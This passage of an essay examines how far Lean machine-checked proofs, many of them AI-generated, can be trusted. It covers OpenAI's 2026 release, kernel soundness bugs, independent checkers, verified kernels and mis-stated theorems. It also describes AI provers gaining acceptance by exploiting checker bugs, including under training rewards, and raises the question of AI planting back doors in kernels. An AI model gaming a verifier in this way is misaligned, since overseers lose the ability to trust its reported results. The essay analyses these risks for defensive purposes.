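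The August release did make the statements easy to find. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, an accompanying file names twelve main theorems and gives the location and axioms of each, so a reader can examine twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", which means AI agents did the review.

### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

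The procedure got a much larger test on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own classification, according to which the model had fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more as they became available.

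The manuscripts were at different stages of checking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the papers in computer science, combinatorics and related fields, repeats a warning from OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The index groups papers on the same result into families and puts a Lean badge on each family that has some formal code.

Some of the unformalised results had problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier research.

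A Lean proof would have exposed both the mistake and the way it spread. The kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign, unless the statement contains the same mistake. If a formal proof uses a result from another paper, that result must either come with its own proof or appear as an axiom or as an assumption in the statement. Readers of ordinary manuscripts have to trace these dependencies themselves. For example, the release contains an answer to a rational-number version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote about it.

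Leech and colleagues put the share of the release with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. A month later, Kevin Buzzard, who leads the community project on Fermat's Last Theorem, gave a similar but more cautious figure in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), writing that around 45% of the papers came with *some* Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, he found about 38 (13%) for which the code does not even state the paper's main theorem.

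Paper 194 is one of these. It contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement already, and he stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code covered everything. He has the impression that the company published before all the formalisations were complete. But a reader who sees only the Lean badge next to the conjecture will wrongly believe that Lean has checked its proof.

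### Buzzard's questions

Buzzard's post on Xena lists four questions to ask about a Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one, before claiming that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal statement in the paper. A Lean expert can often tell quickly, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of new definitions that few people, if any, have checked.

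Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles. This sounds like a formality, and for a short file it is. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox on his own computer, tried to compile them, and very quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it did. Most mathematicians have no such machine, so for the largest proofs they have to rely on someone who does. (Buzzard also had to use the prover's hardware. That is reasonable between cooperating researchers, but a check against a malicious author would need a computer that the author doesn't control.)

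A project can also compile successfully without Lean checking the main proof. This can happen if nothing imports the file that contains the main theorem, so the Lean community's checklist includes confirming that the build covers that file. The checklist also requires a full repository rather than a loose file. Lean and Mathlib change so often that code may compile only with the versions its author used, and a repository records those versions.

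Buzzard reported on 12 November that for many of the OpenAI papers, people had not yet answered all four questions. They could have, but they hadn't run the tests systematically, and he had no reason to think that any would fail. A month earlier, Leech and colleagues had made the narrower observation that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Neither report is evidence that the theorems are false, but it would be wrong to cite the release as hundreds of machine-checked results, because for many of them the public had only OpenAI's word that the whole check had taken place.

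The release also shows how easily one party can fill both roles in comparator. The Lean code that Buzzard examined for paper 194 is in a folder of comparator challenges in OpenAI's repository, so OpenAI, which wanted to convince readers, supplied both the challenge and the solution. The manual allows readers to use someone else's challenge if they first validate it and everything it imports by hand. Without that check, a pass from comparator shows only that OpenAI proved the statement in its own challenge.

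Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, raises the broader objection that a certificate is a poor substitute for human doubt. Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who won't believe anything until compelled to. He thinks Lean mechanises the skeptic's part. He believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority and won't say he *knows* a theorem until he has studied the proof himself.

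That standard is stricter than the safety argument needs, because engineers can safely use a true inequality that they can't prove. Friedman also complained that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had a chance to verify the solutions. That complaint is harder to answer. Even with a good kernel, a skeptic who accepts the prover's wording of the question and the prover's report of the answer has left most of the checking undone.

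One of the most important results in the release was also one of the easiest to check. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of fixed width before. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues note that this leaves little room to rig the statement, and they point to a separate replication of the Lean check.

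## Errors in the checking programs

Running a Lean check again on another computer, as someone did for the result on the zeta function, guards against a tampered machine but not against a mistake in the kernel, because the second run would repeat it. Premise 1, that an accepted proof is valid, depends on how many such mistakes there are and how likely a prover is to find them.

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration that used Lean, defines a soundness bug as a kernel bug that allows proofs of false statements. Someone can use such a bug to get the kernel to accept a proof of `False`. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone with that proof can also prove both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation. Unlike a proof that relies on a false axiom, a proof that exploits a soundness bug can have a normal axiom list.

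The paper calls these bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". Other proof assistants have them too. The issue tracker for Agda, which is related to Lean and Rocq, has a label for proofs of `False`, and at one count 9 open and 74 closed reports carried it.

In 2026 people began seriously using AI models to look for soundness bugs. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for proofs of `False` in Rocq, Lean and several other Lean checkers, with tips from experts. In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July. The bug was fairly harmless because an attacker could use it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already fake a proof more directly. It did not affect comparator, which keeps the author's code away from the kernel. Another bug, which did get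 past comparator, followed three days later.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. According to de Moura, Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, and a patched version, Lean 4.32.2, came out the same day.

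The missing check concerned inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, one can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition uses the type "tree" inside another type, "list", and the kernel first rewrites such nested definitions in a simpler form. If a type had a parameter that none of its building rules mentioned, the rewriting dropped the parameter. The kernel then checked only the rewritten version, so an attacker could put a nonsensical expression in the dropped position without the kernel rejecting it. Ordinary Lean code couldn't do this, because the elaborator checks that position, but Kumar's file contained code that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

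The false proof also passed a version of nanoda, the main independent checker, that was about a week old. This version inspected the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a larger object, such as the proof of r out of a proof of "r and s". nanoda didn't check the name of the type that the component was supposed to come from. It therefore wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, and the same file passed both checkers.

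Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so a reader with an up-to-date copy would have been safe. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's kernels at the Lean FRO, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like this one.

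According to the post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the proof could find the cheating, and so could Claude. The post proposes a bet on whether a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year. Kumar had published the proof partly as a stunt to promote his company, which uses a rival proof checker. A proof by someone who wanted to hide the trick would be harder to catch, especially in a library of 17 million lines.

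### Three more routes to False

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Selsam later reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with OpenAI's internal models, and Lean 4.34.0 fixed them on 14 September. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they threatened readers of untrusted proofs much more than mathematicians checking their own work.

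One error was in how the kernel stored the results of comparisons. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal. Its test never wrongly reports an equality, but it sometimes misses a true one. To save time, the kernel stored the matches it found and chained them together. If A had matched B and B had matched C, it treated A and C as equal, even when comparing them directly would have failed. The result for A and C therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. An attacker could use this to make the kernel accept a definition whose type did not match its computation rule. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits, and nanoda rejected both. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

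Another fault was in the check that stops users from extracting data from proofs. The statement "some whole number is below 5" has a proof that uses 2 and another that uses 3. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so if users could extract the number from a proof, 2 would equal 3. Before allowing an extraction, the kernel therefore checks whether the object is a proof. In some cases it couldn't determine this, and it treated the object as ordinary data instead of rejecting it. nanoda had the same fault and also accepted the false proof.

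The last route used a bug in the runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean is running. The runtime counts how many parts of the program are using each object, so that it can free the object's memory when none are. The counter had 32 bits, and the runtime didn't check whether it had overflowed. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the counter past its maximum so that it wrapped around. The kernel could then keep using memory that the runtime had already freed, and the attacker could use this to prove `False`. With the fix, the runtime never frees an object whose counter has overflowed.

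A kernel with perfect logic would not have prevented this last attack, because the kernel depends on the code underneath it. *Who watches the watchers* describes an earlier memory bug in the same runtime, which came to light in April. Lean also relies on the outside library GMP for arithmetic on very large numbers. Since version 4.34.0, Lean will not build with older versions of GMP, because their bugs could make its results unsound in rare cases.

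The compiler is an even larger target. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits shows a proof of the theorem that fits in a screenshot, complete with blue check marks. The proof relies on a function that extracts part of a string. Given an extremely large starting position, the function returned an empty string according to Lean's logic, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Combining the two results gives a contradiction. The developers merged a fix for a memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days. The bug was not in the kernel. The proof used native evaluation and so depended on an extra axiom, which `#print axioms` revealed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that other compiler bugs had already produced proofs of `False` in this way.

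### Why the amount of searching matters

Lean's developers usually fix these bugs within hours or days. A rare bug hardly matters to a human mathematician who wants to prove a theorem, because nobody carefully arranges 18 gigabytes of memory by accident. It matters more with an AI system that makes millions of attempts, because even a small chance of triggering the bug on each attempt adds up.

Let a be the chance that a search finds a genuine proof, and let e be the chance that it finds a false proof that the checker accepts. The share of accepted proofs that are genuine is then

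a / (a + e)

Suppose, for illustration, that a system works on 100,000 problems of moderate difficulty. It produces genuine proofs for 10% of them and false proofs that the checker accepts for 0.1%. That gives 10,000 genuine proofs and 100 false ones, so 99% of the accepted proofs are genuine. If the system then works on 100,000 famous open problems and produces genuine proofs for only 0.1% of them, with the same rate of accepted false proofs, it produces 100 of each, and only half of the accepted proofs are genuine. The proportion falls, even though the checker is the same, because genuine proofs are rarer and accepted false proofs are as common as before.

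More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they don't make an accepted proof more likely to be genuine. Each attempt has a chance a of producing a genuine proof and a chance e of producing an invalid one that the checker accepts. If the system keeps trying a problem until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted proof is genuine is again a / (a + e). If the statement is false, a is zero, and every accepted proof is invalid, however small e is.

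A second checker can restore confidence. If it wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the false proofs that fool the first, then on the famous problems e falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%, and the genuine share rises from 50% to 99.9%.

The value of e depends on the prover as well as the checker. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) measured something close to it by listing the axioms of every proof that Lean had accepted and removing any proof that depended on `sorryAx`. The `apply?` bug that DeepSeek's prover had exploited can cause this dependence. The audit removed 4 solutions at one search budget and 8 at another. Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, had none to remove. The weakness was in Lean's front end, and a stricter check would have caught it, so these numbers don't estimate e for the kernel. But false proofs can turn up in ordinary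 benchmark runs, even when nobody is attempting an attack.

Training can raise e further if it rewards a prover for exploiting a bug, so *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest available checks in the reward as well as in tests of the finished model.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. Once a system has a proof of `False`, it can prove any statement, so its e may stay close to zero for months and then jump to nearly 100% on every problem at once. Even if 99% of its proofs over the previous year were genuine, its users could infer nothing from that about the proofs that came afterwards.

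### Proof checking against an adversary

Some people who work on formal verification conclude that interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust, meaning that it doesn't withstand deliberate attempts to break it. Proof assistants were built to help people avoid their own mistakes. An attacker can exploit the custom notation and tactics that make Lean pleasant to use.

This is a good argument against trusting the blue check marks. It is weaker against a setup where only finished proof terms reach the kernel, because the attacker then has to find a flaw in a fairly small program with fixed rules. After the Collatz case, some people suggested restricting the code that authors can run in Lean. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could always write the compiled files directly. De Moura thinks the kernel has to reject bad input, whatever produced it.

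People can also repeat a proof check later, which is an advantage over most other safeguards. If they discover a kernel bug in July, they can fix it and recheck every proof accepted in June. Correcting a human reviewer who was misled by a persuasive argument is much harder. But rechecking can't undo anything people did with a false theorem in the meantime, such as building a bridge that relied on it.

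### Do different checkers make different mistakes?

The increase from 50% to 99.9% depended on the assumption that the second checker almost never accepts a false proof that the first has accepted. The bugs of 2026 give a rough idea of how realistic that is.

| Bug in Lean | What was not checked | How other checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz, July | A parameter dropped during rewriting | Current nanoda rejects the proof; an old nanoda accepted it through a separate bug; lean4lean had the same bug as Lean |
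| Stored comparisons, September | Whether chained matches would also succeed directly | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Proofs and data, September | Whether an unclear case was a proof | nanoda had the same bug; lean4lean is believed not to |
| Memory counter, September | Whether the counter had overflowed | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

No bug in the table led every checker to accept a false proof, which is the best argument for running several. But nanoda had one of the three September bugs. If a second checker accepts a third of the false proofs that the first accepts, the share of genuine proofs on the famous problems rises only from 50% to 75%. Three bugs are far too few for a real estimate, and nanoda caught everything in the earlier batch, but one in a thousand still looks optimistic.

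Checkers share mistakes for several reasons. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author had ported the faulty code from the official kernel. Programs that use the same runtime or compiler inherit its memory bugs. Even programmers who never look at each other's code can make the same mistake in a difficult part of Lean's logic.

The Collatz case shows that independent checkers can accept the same false proof even when their bugs are unrelated. De Moura takes the fact that the bugs were unrelated as evidence that checking with an independent kernel still works, since an attacker needed two bugs instead of one. Needing two does make an attack harder, but multiplying the two error rates would badly underestimate the danger. That calculation assumes that false proofs occur at random, so that one accepted by Lean would be accepted by nanoda only by chance. Kumar's proof triggered both bugs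 in the same expression. A system rewarded only when both checkers accept a proof will search for such combinations, and if it has found a bug in each, it can build a proof that exploits both. The number of checkers then matters less than whether each has an unpatched bug that the system can find.

Users need current versions of the checkers because attackers can use published bug reports to find flaws in old ones. The developers of comparator now track nanoda daily for this reason.

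### The Kernel Arena and the verified kernels

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site for comparing proof checkers. In February 2026 it had five checkers, as Breitner reported on the Lean forum. By late November it had 36, including one written in COBOL. Each has to reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones, which range from tiny exercises to the whole of Mathlib and OpenAI's proof about fluids. A checker may decline a test that uses features it doesn't support.

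The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one. Six of those nine accept the same one, a test about nested types and the rule that all proofs of a statement are equal, so mistakes do cluster. (The six include the slow and fast versions of one checker, and another that has a Fortran sibling, so they may represent only four separate efforts. Counting the names on the list overstates how many independent opinions a reader can get.)

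The tests are public, so programmers can fix their checkers until they pass, and many tests exist because somebody had already found the bug they test for. A perfect score therefore shows that a checker avoids known mistakes, but passing 97 tests can't prove that it never accepts an invalid proof.

A proof about the checking program could rule out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz case. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under close supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, set theory contains a model of it, meaning a world of sets in which everything it accepted is true. Since `False` is true in no such world, con-leche can't accept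 a proof of it, provided that set theory is consistent and the running program behaves like the one in the theorem. Con-leche is also no slower than the official kernel, as it needs about 30% fewer instructions to check Mathlib.

A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche misbehave, so Breitner used AI to translate it into a Rust program called con-ron. He then proved, with a tool called Aeneas, that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof that exploits a bug in Lean's compiler would have to exploit a similar bug in Rust's to get past both. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all five of Lean's kernels and also uses a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory.

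This reasoning is circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If that kernel has a bug, the proof could be wrong. People can reduce the circularity by rechecking the proof with other kernels, but they can't eliminate it.

The time checking takes may become a more practical limit. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels won't scale to the largest developments. One repository already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. If users stop running the second checker because it takes too long, they lose the benefit of an independent check.

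### Paulson's and Hales's criticisms

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written two days after the Collatz bug was reported, argues that Lean's developers put too much in the kernel in the first place. Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle, another proof assistant. In systems like it, the kernel knows only a few basic rules. The developers build inductive types and recursive functions out of those rules, with a lot of tedious work, and a mistake in that work can't produce a contradiction because it all happens outside the kernel. Lean's kernel has nested inductive types built in, and that is where the Collatz bug was. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends the provers HOL Light and HOL4, or best of all Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. (Kumar, the author of the Collatz stunt, is one of Candle's creators.)

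Paulson is just as sceptical about independent checkers. Lean keeps a full proof term so that other programs can check it, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Two months later, nanoda had rejected several exploits that Lean's kernel accepted, so a second checker does sometimes help. A narrower version of Paulson's point still holds, because people found those bugs by searching for them with AI, not by noticing that two checkers disagreed about somebody's theorem. But proof terms also let people check an untrusted AI system's proof without running code the system wrote. A proof assistant that doesn't keep proof terms produces no comparable object to check. Paulson seems to be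 right about the size of the kernel, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler ones.

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture and led its formalisation, discusses Lean's reliability in the October essay for mathematicians and is reassuring about the theory behind Lean. Lean's logic is a version of the calculus of inductive constructions, a type theory. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into such a type theory, and a version of the type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore have little reason to distrust the rules that Lean is supposed to follow.

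Hales worries more about the software and who maintains it. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reports in *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026) ("What is Terence Tao 'afraid' of?") that Hales asks how anyone can show that the AI models that scanned Lean's kernel for flaws did not leave hidden flaws or even a back door. His question bears on the safety argument's central claim, that people can use a theorem without trusting the AI system that proved it, because AI systems now find the kernel's bugs, help with the repairs, and write new kernels.

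The verified kernels answer part of this. If Claude had planted a back door in con-leche's checking algorithm, the consistency proof should have failed, whatever Claude's motives were. A back door in the official kernel would be a problem for people who use only that kernel, but they can reduce the risk by also running con-leche. Somebody still has to read the statement of the consistency theorem, confirm that it describes the program people actually run, and check its proof with a kernel they already trust. Hales's question is easiest to answer if at least one checker comes from people who didn't rely on the same models.

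Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, rejects both the view that a paper with Lean code is definitely correct and the view that Lean verification tells us little because the kernel had a bug and AI systems cheat. The bugs of 2026 change very little for an ordinary theorem whose author has no interest in attacking Lean. But when a system has made millions of attempts and produced a surprising theorem, acceptance by one kernel is not enough, and a reader should want the proof to pass several current checkers and some understanding of why the theorem is true.

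### The consistency of the logic

All these checkers enforce the same rules. If those rules allowed a proof of `False`, every correct checker would accept it, and agreement among 36 of them would not be evidence that a theorem is true.

The worry that each guarantee needs another guarantee behind it is old. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, name "Regress" as one of three fatal flaws in automated proof-solving. They open with a dialogue by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in which a character asks how we know that proof checking is always accurate. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. DeMillo and Lipton think OpenAI's mass release of manuscripts bypasses that process.

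In logic, the regress comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. His argument starts with a consistent theory T that can do basic arithmetic, for which he found a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in T".

- Suppose T proved G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so T could also prove that G has a proof. But G says that it has none, so T would contradict itself. If T is consistent, then, G has no proof in T.
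- T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself. It can therefore prove "if T is consistent, then G".
- If T could also prove "T is consistent", it could put the two together and prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent.

A theory's proof of its own consistency wouldn't reassure anyone in any case, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent.

The theorem about con-leche assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, so it doesn't break Gödel's rule. That theory is the usual one, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, plus the assumption that there are some inaccessible cardinals, which are sets too large to reach from smaller ones by the ordinary operations. In a 2023 exchange on the Lean forum, Jason Rute and Mario Carneiro discussed the soundness of Lean in these terms, as meaning that everything Lean proves from its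 standard axioms holds in set theory with infinitely many such cardinals. Carneiro had worked out the translation from Lean to set theory in a thesis.

Theorems differ in how much they depend on this. Consistency is enough for Π₁ statements such as Fermat's Last Theorem, where anyone can test a particular choice of numbers by arithmetic. Other statements, as Kang and Kim point out, need Lean's logic to be sound, which is a stronger condition. The Collatz conjecture, as usually stated, is one example. If some starting number never reaches 1, a finite calculation might never reveal this, so a consistent theory could still wrongly prove that the number eventually reaches 1.

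People have to accept consistency on other grounds. Mathematicians have used set theory for more than a century, and many have looked for a contradiction in the standard axioms without finding one. They have also studied the additional large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, for a long time and found no contradiction. The bugs described here all came from programs that failed to follow Lean's logic, not from the logic itself. A contradiction in set theory would also undermine most of modern mathematics, including proofs written by people, so the safety argument takes on no special risk by assuming that there isn't one. Someone who wants to assume less can ask for a proof in HOL Light, whose simple type theory needs no inaccessible cardinals, though a few theorems in Lean may have no counterpart there.

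## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

An accepted proof may prove something other than what its readers have in mind, even if the logic is consistent and the kernel has no bugs. Premise 2 rules this out, but a kernel cannot test that premise because it receives only the Lean code, not the English sentence the code is supposed to express.

Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena contains a short example. With the letters changed, it is:

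```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

Lean accepts this definition, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, written `ℕ`, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake like this usually does little damage, because nobody can prove the false statement and the author eventually looks for the reason. The mistake is more harmful when users submit both a conjecture and its negation to a theorem oracle. The oracle would quickly prove the negation, and the users would conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

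Mistakes that make a formal statement weaker than intended are more dangerous than those that make it stronger, because a proof of the weaker statement establishes less than people believe. A proof of a stronger statement does no harm, because the intended theorem follows from it.

### How a statement goes wrong

Many mistakes come from definitions that differ from ordinary usage. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's libraries supply values where mathematicians would call the result undefined. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists the usual examples: 2/0 is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers.

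Division of natural numbers also drops the remainder. A maintainer of one project described on the Lean forum how GitHub Copilot had translated an inequality containing n^(3/2). Lean evaluated 3/2 as 1, so the term became n. The code passed Lean's type checks and "looked" right to the maintainer, who blamed the oversight on a careless review. The project had already proved the wrong inequality and had to remove the proof.

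Other statements have hypotheses that no object satisfies. A theorem about all such objects is then vacuously true, just as "all the unicorns in London are white" is true because London has no unicorns. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, defined the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But any sequence matches itself when shifted by 0 places, so 0 always counted as a smaller period. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a prover could finish the problem without doing any combinatorics.

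Translators also leave things out. One problem in the benchmark ProverBench uses u as shorthand for y − 2x. The Lean version omits this definition, so the equation would have to hold for every u, and it doesn't. Another benchmark problem requires proving an inequality and finding the cases where the two sides are equal, but its Lean version contains only the inequality.

Deciding whether an omission matters takes mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* criticises a Lean exercise for omitting an assumption the paper calls essential, that a vector space has finite dimension. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean does, so the omission makes the theorem stronger.

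An author can also redefine notation, as Rute did with the plus sign, and comparator catches this only if someone trustworthy wrote the challenge file.

### A false Goldbach theorem that passes every check

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a misleading theorem on purpose, to see whether it would pass Lean's strictest checks. The starting point was Goldbach's conjecture in the form "every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes". The primes p and q therefore have to satisfy

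p + q = n

Karazoupis replaced this with

(p + q) − n = 0

For ordinary integers, the two equations are equivalent. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 if the ordinary result would be negative, so the second equation holds whenever p + q is *at most* n. The altered theorem means only that for every even n from 6 upwards, some pair of odd primes has a sum no larger than n. The pair (3, 3) always works. For n = 20, for example, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0, so the condition holds.

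Written out in Lean, a theorem of this kind and its whole proof take only a few lines:

```
theorem altered (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The last line supplies 3 for both primes, confirms that 3 is prime and isn't 2, and uses the arithmetic tactic `omega` to get 6 − n = 0 from the assumption that n is at least 6. It never uses the assumption that n is even, which is a warning sign. Two odd primes can't add up to an odd number, so any real proof of Goldbach's conjecture would have to use that assumption.

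Karazoupis submitted the altered theorem to an online version of comparator, and all six of its kernel checks accepted it, correctly, because the theorem is true. It uses Lean's normal definitions of "prime" and of subtraction and adds no axioms. The same online tool can also evaluate numbers, and doing so at n = 20 exposed the problem, because the two numbers are 3 and 3, which add up to only 6.

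A separate program then used exact integers to test the pair (3, 3) on all 999,998 even numbers from 6 to 2,000,000. The pair adds up to the target only for 6, so the other 999,997 were false positives. That count follows from 3 + 3 = 6 and is not an error rate. Testing n = 8 alone would have revealed the flaw.

The experiment is not evidence against Goldbach's conjecture, and Karazoupis says clearly that it reveals no fault in the kernels. It reveals none in comparator either, which assumes that the challenge statement is correct. A Lean expert would probably notice the subtraction in such a short statement, but Karazoupis worries about the same flaw in one definition among millions of lines of AI-written code. However, the risk grows with the length of the definitions that the final statement uses, not with the length of the proof.

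### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result as a written paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, with a Lean version. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code does not verify the paper. Their three claims have very different consequences.

A Lean proof can differ from the written proof it was meant to formalise. In a simple first example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof relied on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked ChatGPT to put that argument into Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean's acceptance of this proof is therefore no evidence that the written one is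 correct.

They found two differences of this general kind in the fluid proof. One concerns a lemma that undoes a differential operator and bounds m derivatives of the result in terms of derivatives of the input. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both proofs sum a series over pairs of whole numbers k. Undoing the operator multiplies each term by roughly the size of k, and each extra derivative of the input divides it by the same amount. Four extra derivatives leave terms of about 1/|k|³, which is small enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof works with 1/|k|⁴, so it needs a fifth. Its lemma is weaker, but the functions are smooth, so the extra derivative always exists.

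The other difference is in a bound on the fluid's pressure, which helps show that two solutions must be the same. The bound in the paper depends on the local size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The Lean argument avoids a theorem that the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

None of this affects the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Only the final statement has to be right. OpenAI took its statement from a public collection written by others and changed only technical details such as notation and imports, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection.

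The difference matters to people who study the written paper or want to reuse its lemmas, since they can't rely on Lean for those. OpenAI describes its repository as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate for the main theorem but overstated for the lemmas. Anyone who wants Lean to support the written argument has to translate it into Lean step by step. *FaithSieve* (2026) takes this approach, and counts a Lean result as strong evidence only if the Lean statement concerns the right step and expresses it faithfully.

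Lean projects normally differ from their sources. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collects 4,076 such differences and reports that even leading models often attempt a literal translation that proves impossible, then use millions of tokens on workarounds. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared parts of Claude's proof with the papers it draws on and found that some intermediate results cover only the special curves the proof needs, while others use different definitions. The final statement matches Mathlib's, and none of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error.

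**Other translations have failed in practice.** In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements from one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book the system had succeeded on exactly the results that Mathlib already contained.

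These reports cover individual books rather than all 26, but they concern the statements themselves, so they are more directly relevant to premise 2 than the lemmas about fluids are. They also matter for deciding who should do the checking, since Meta's project tested whether its translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI models.

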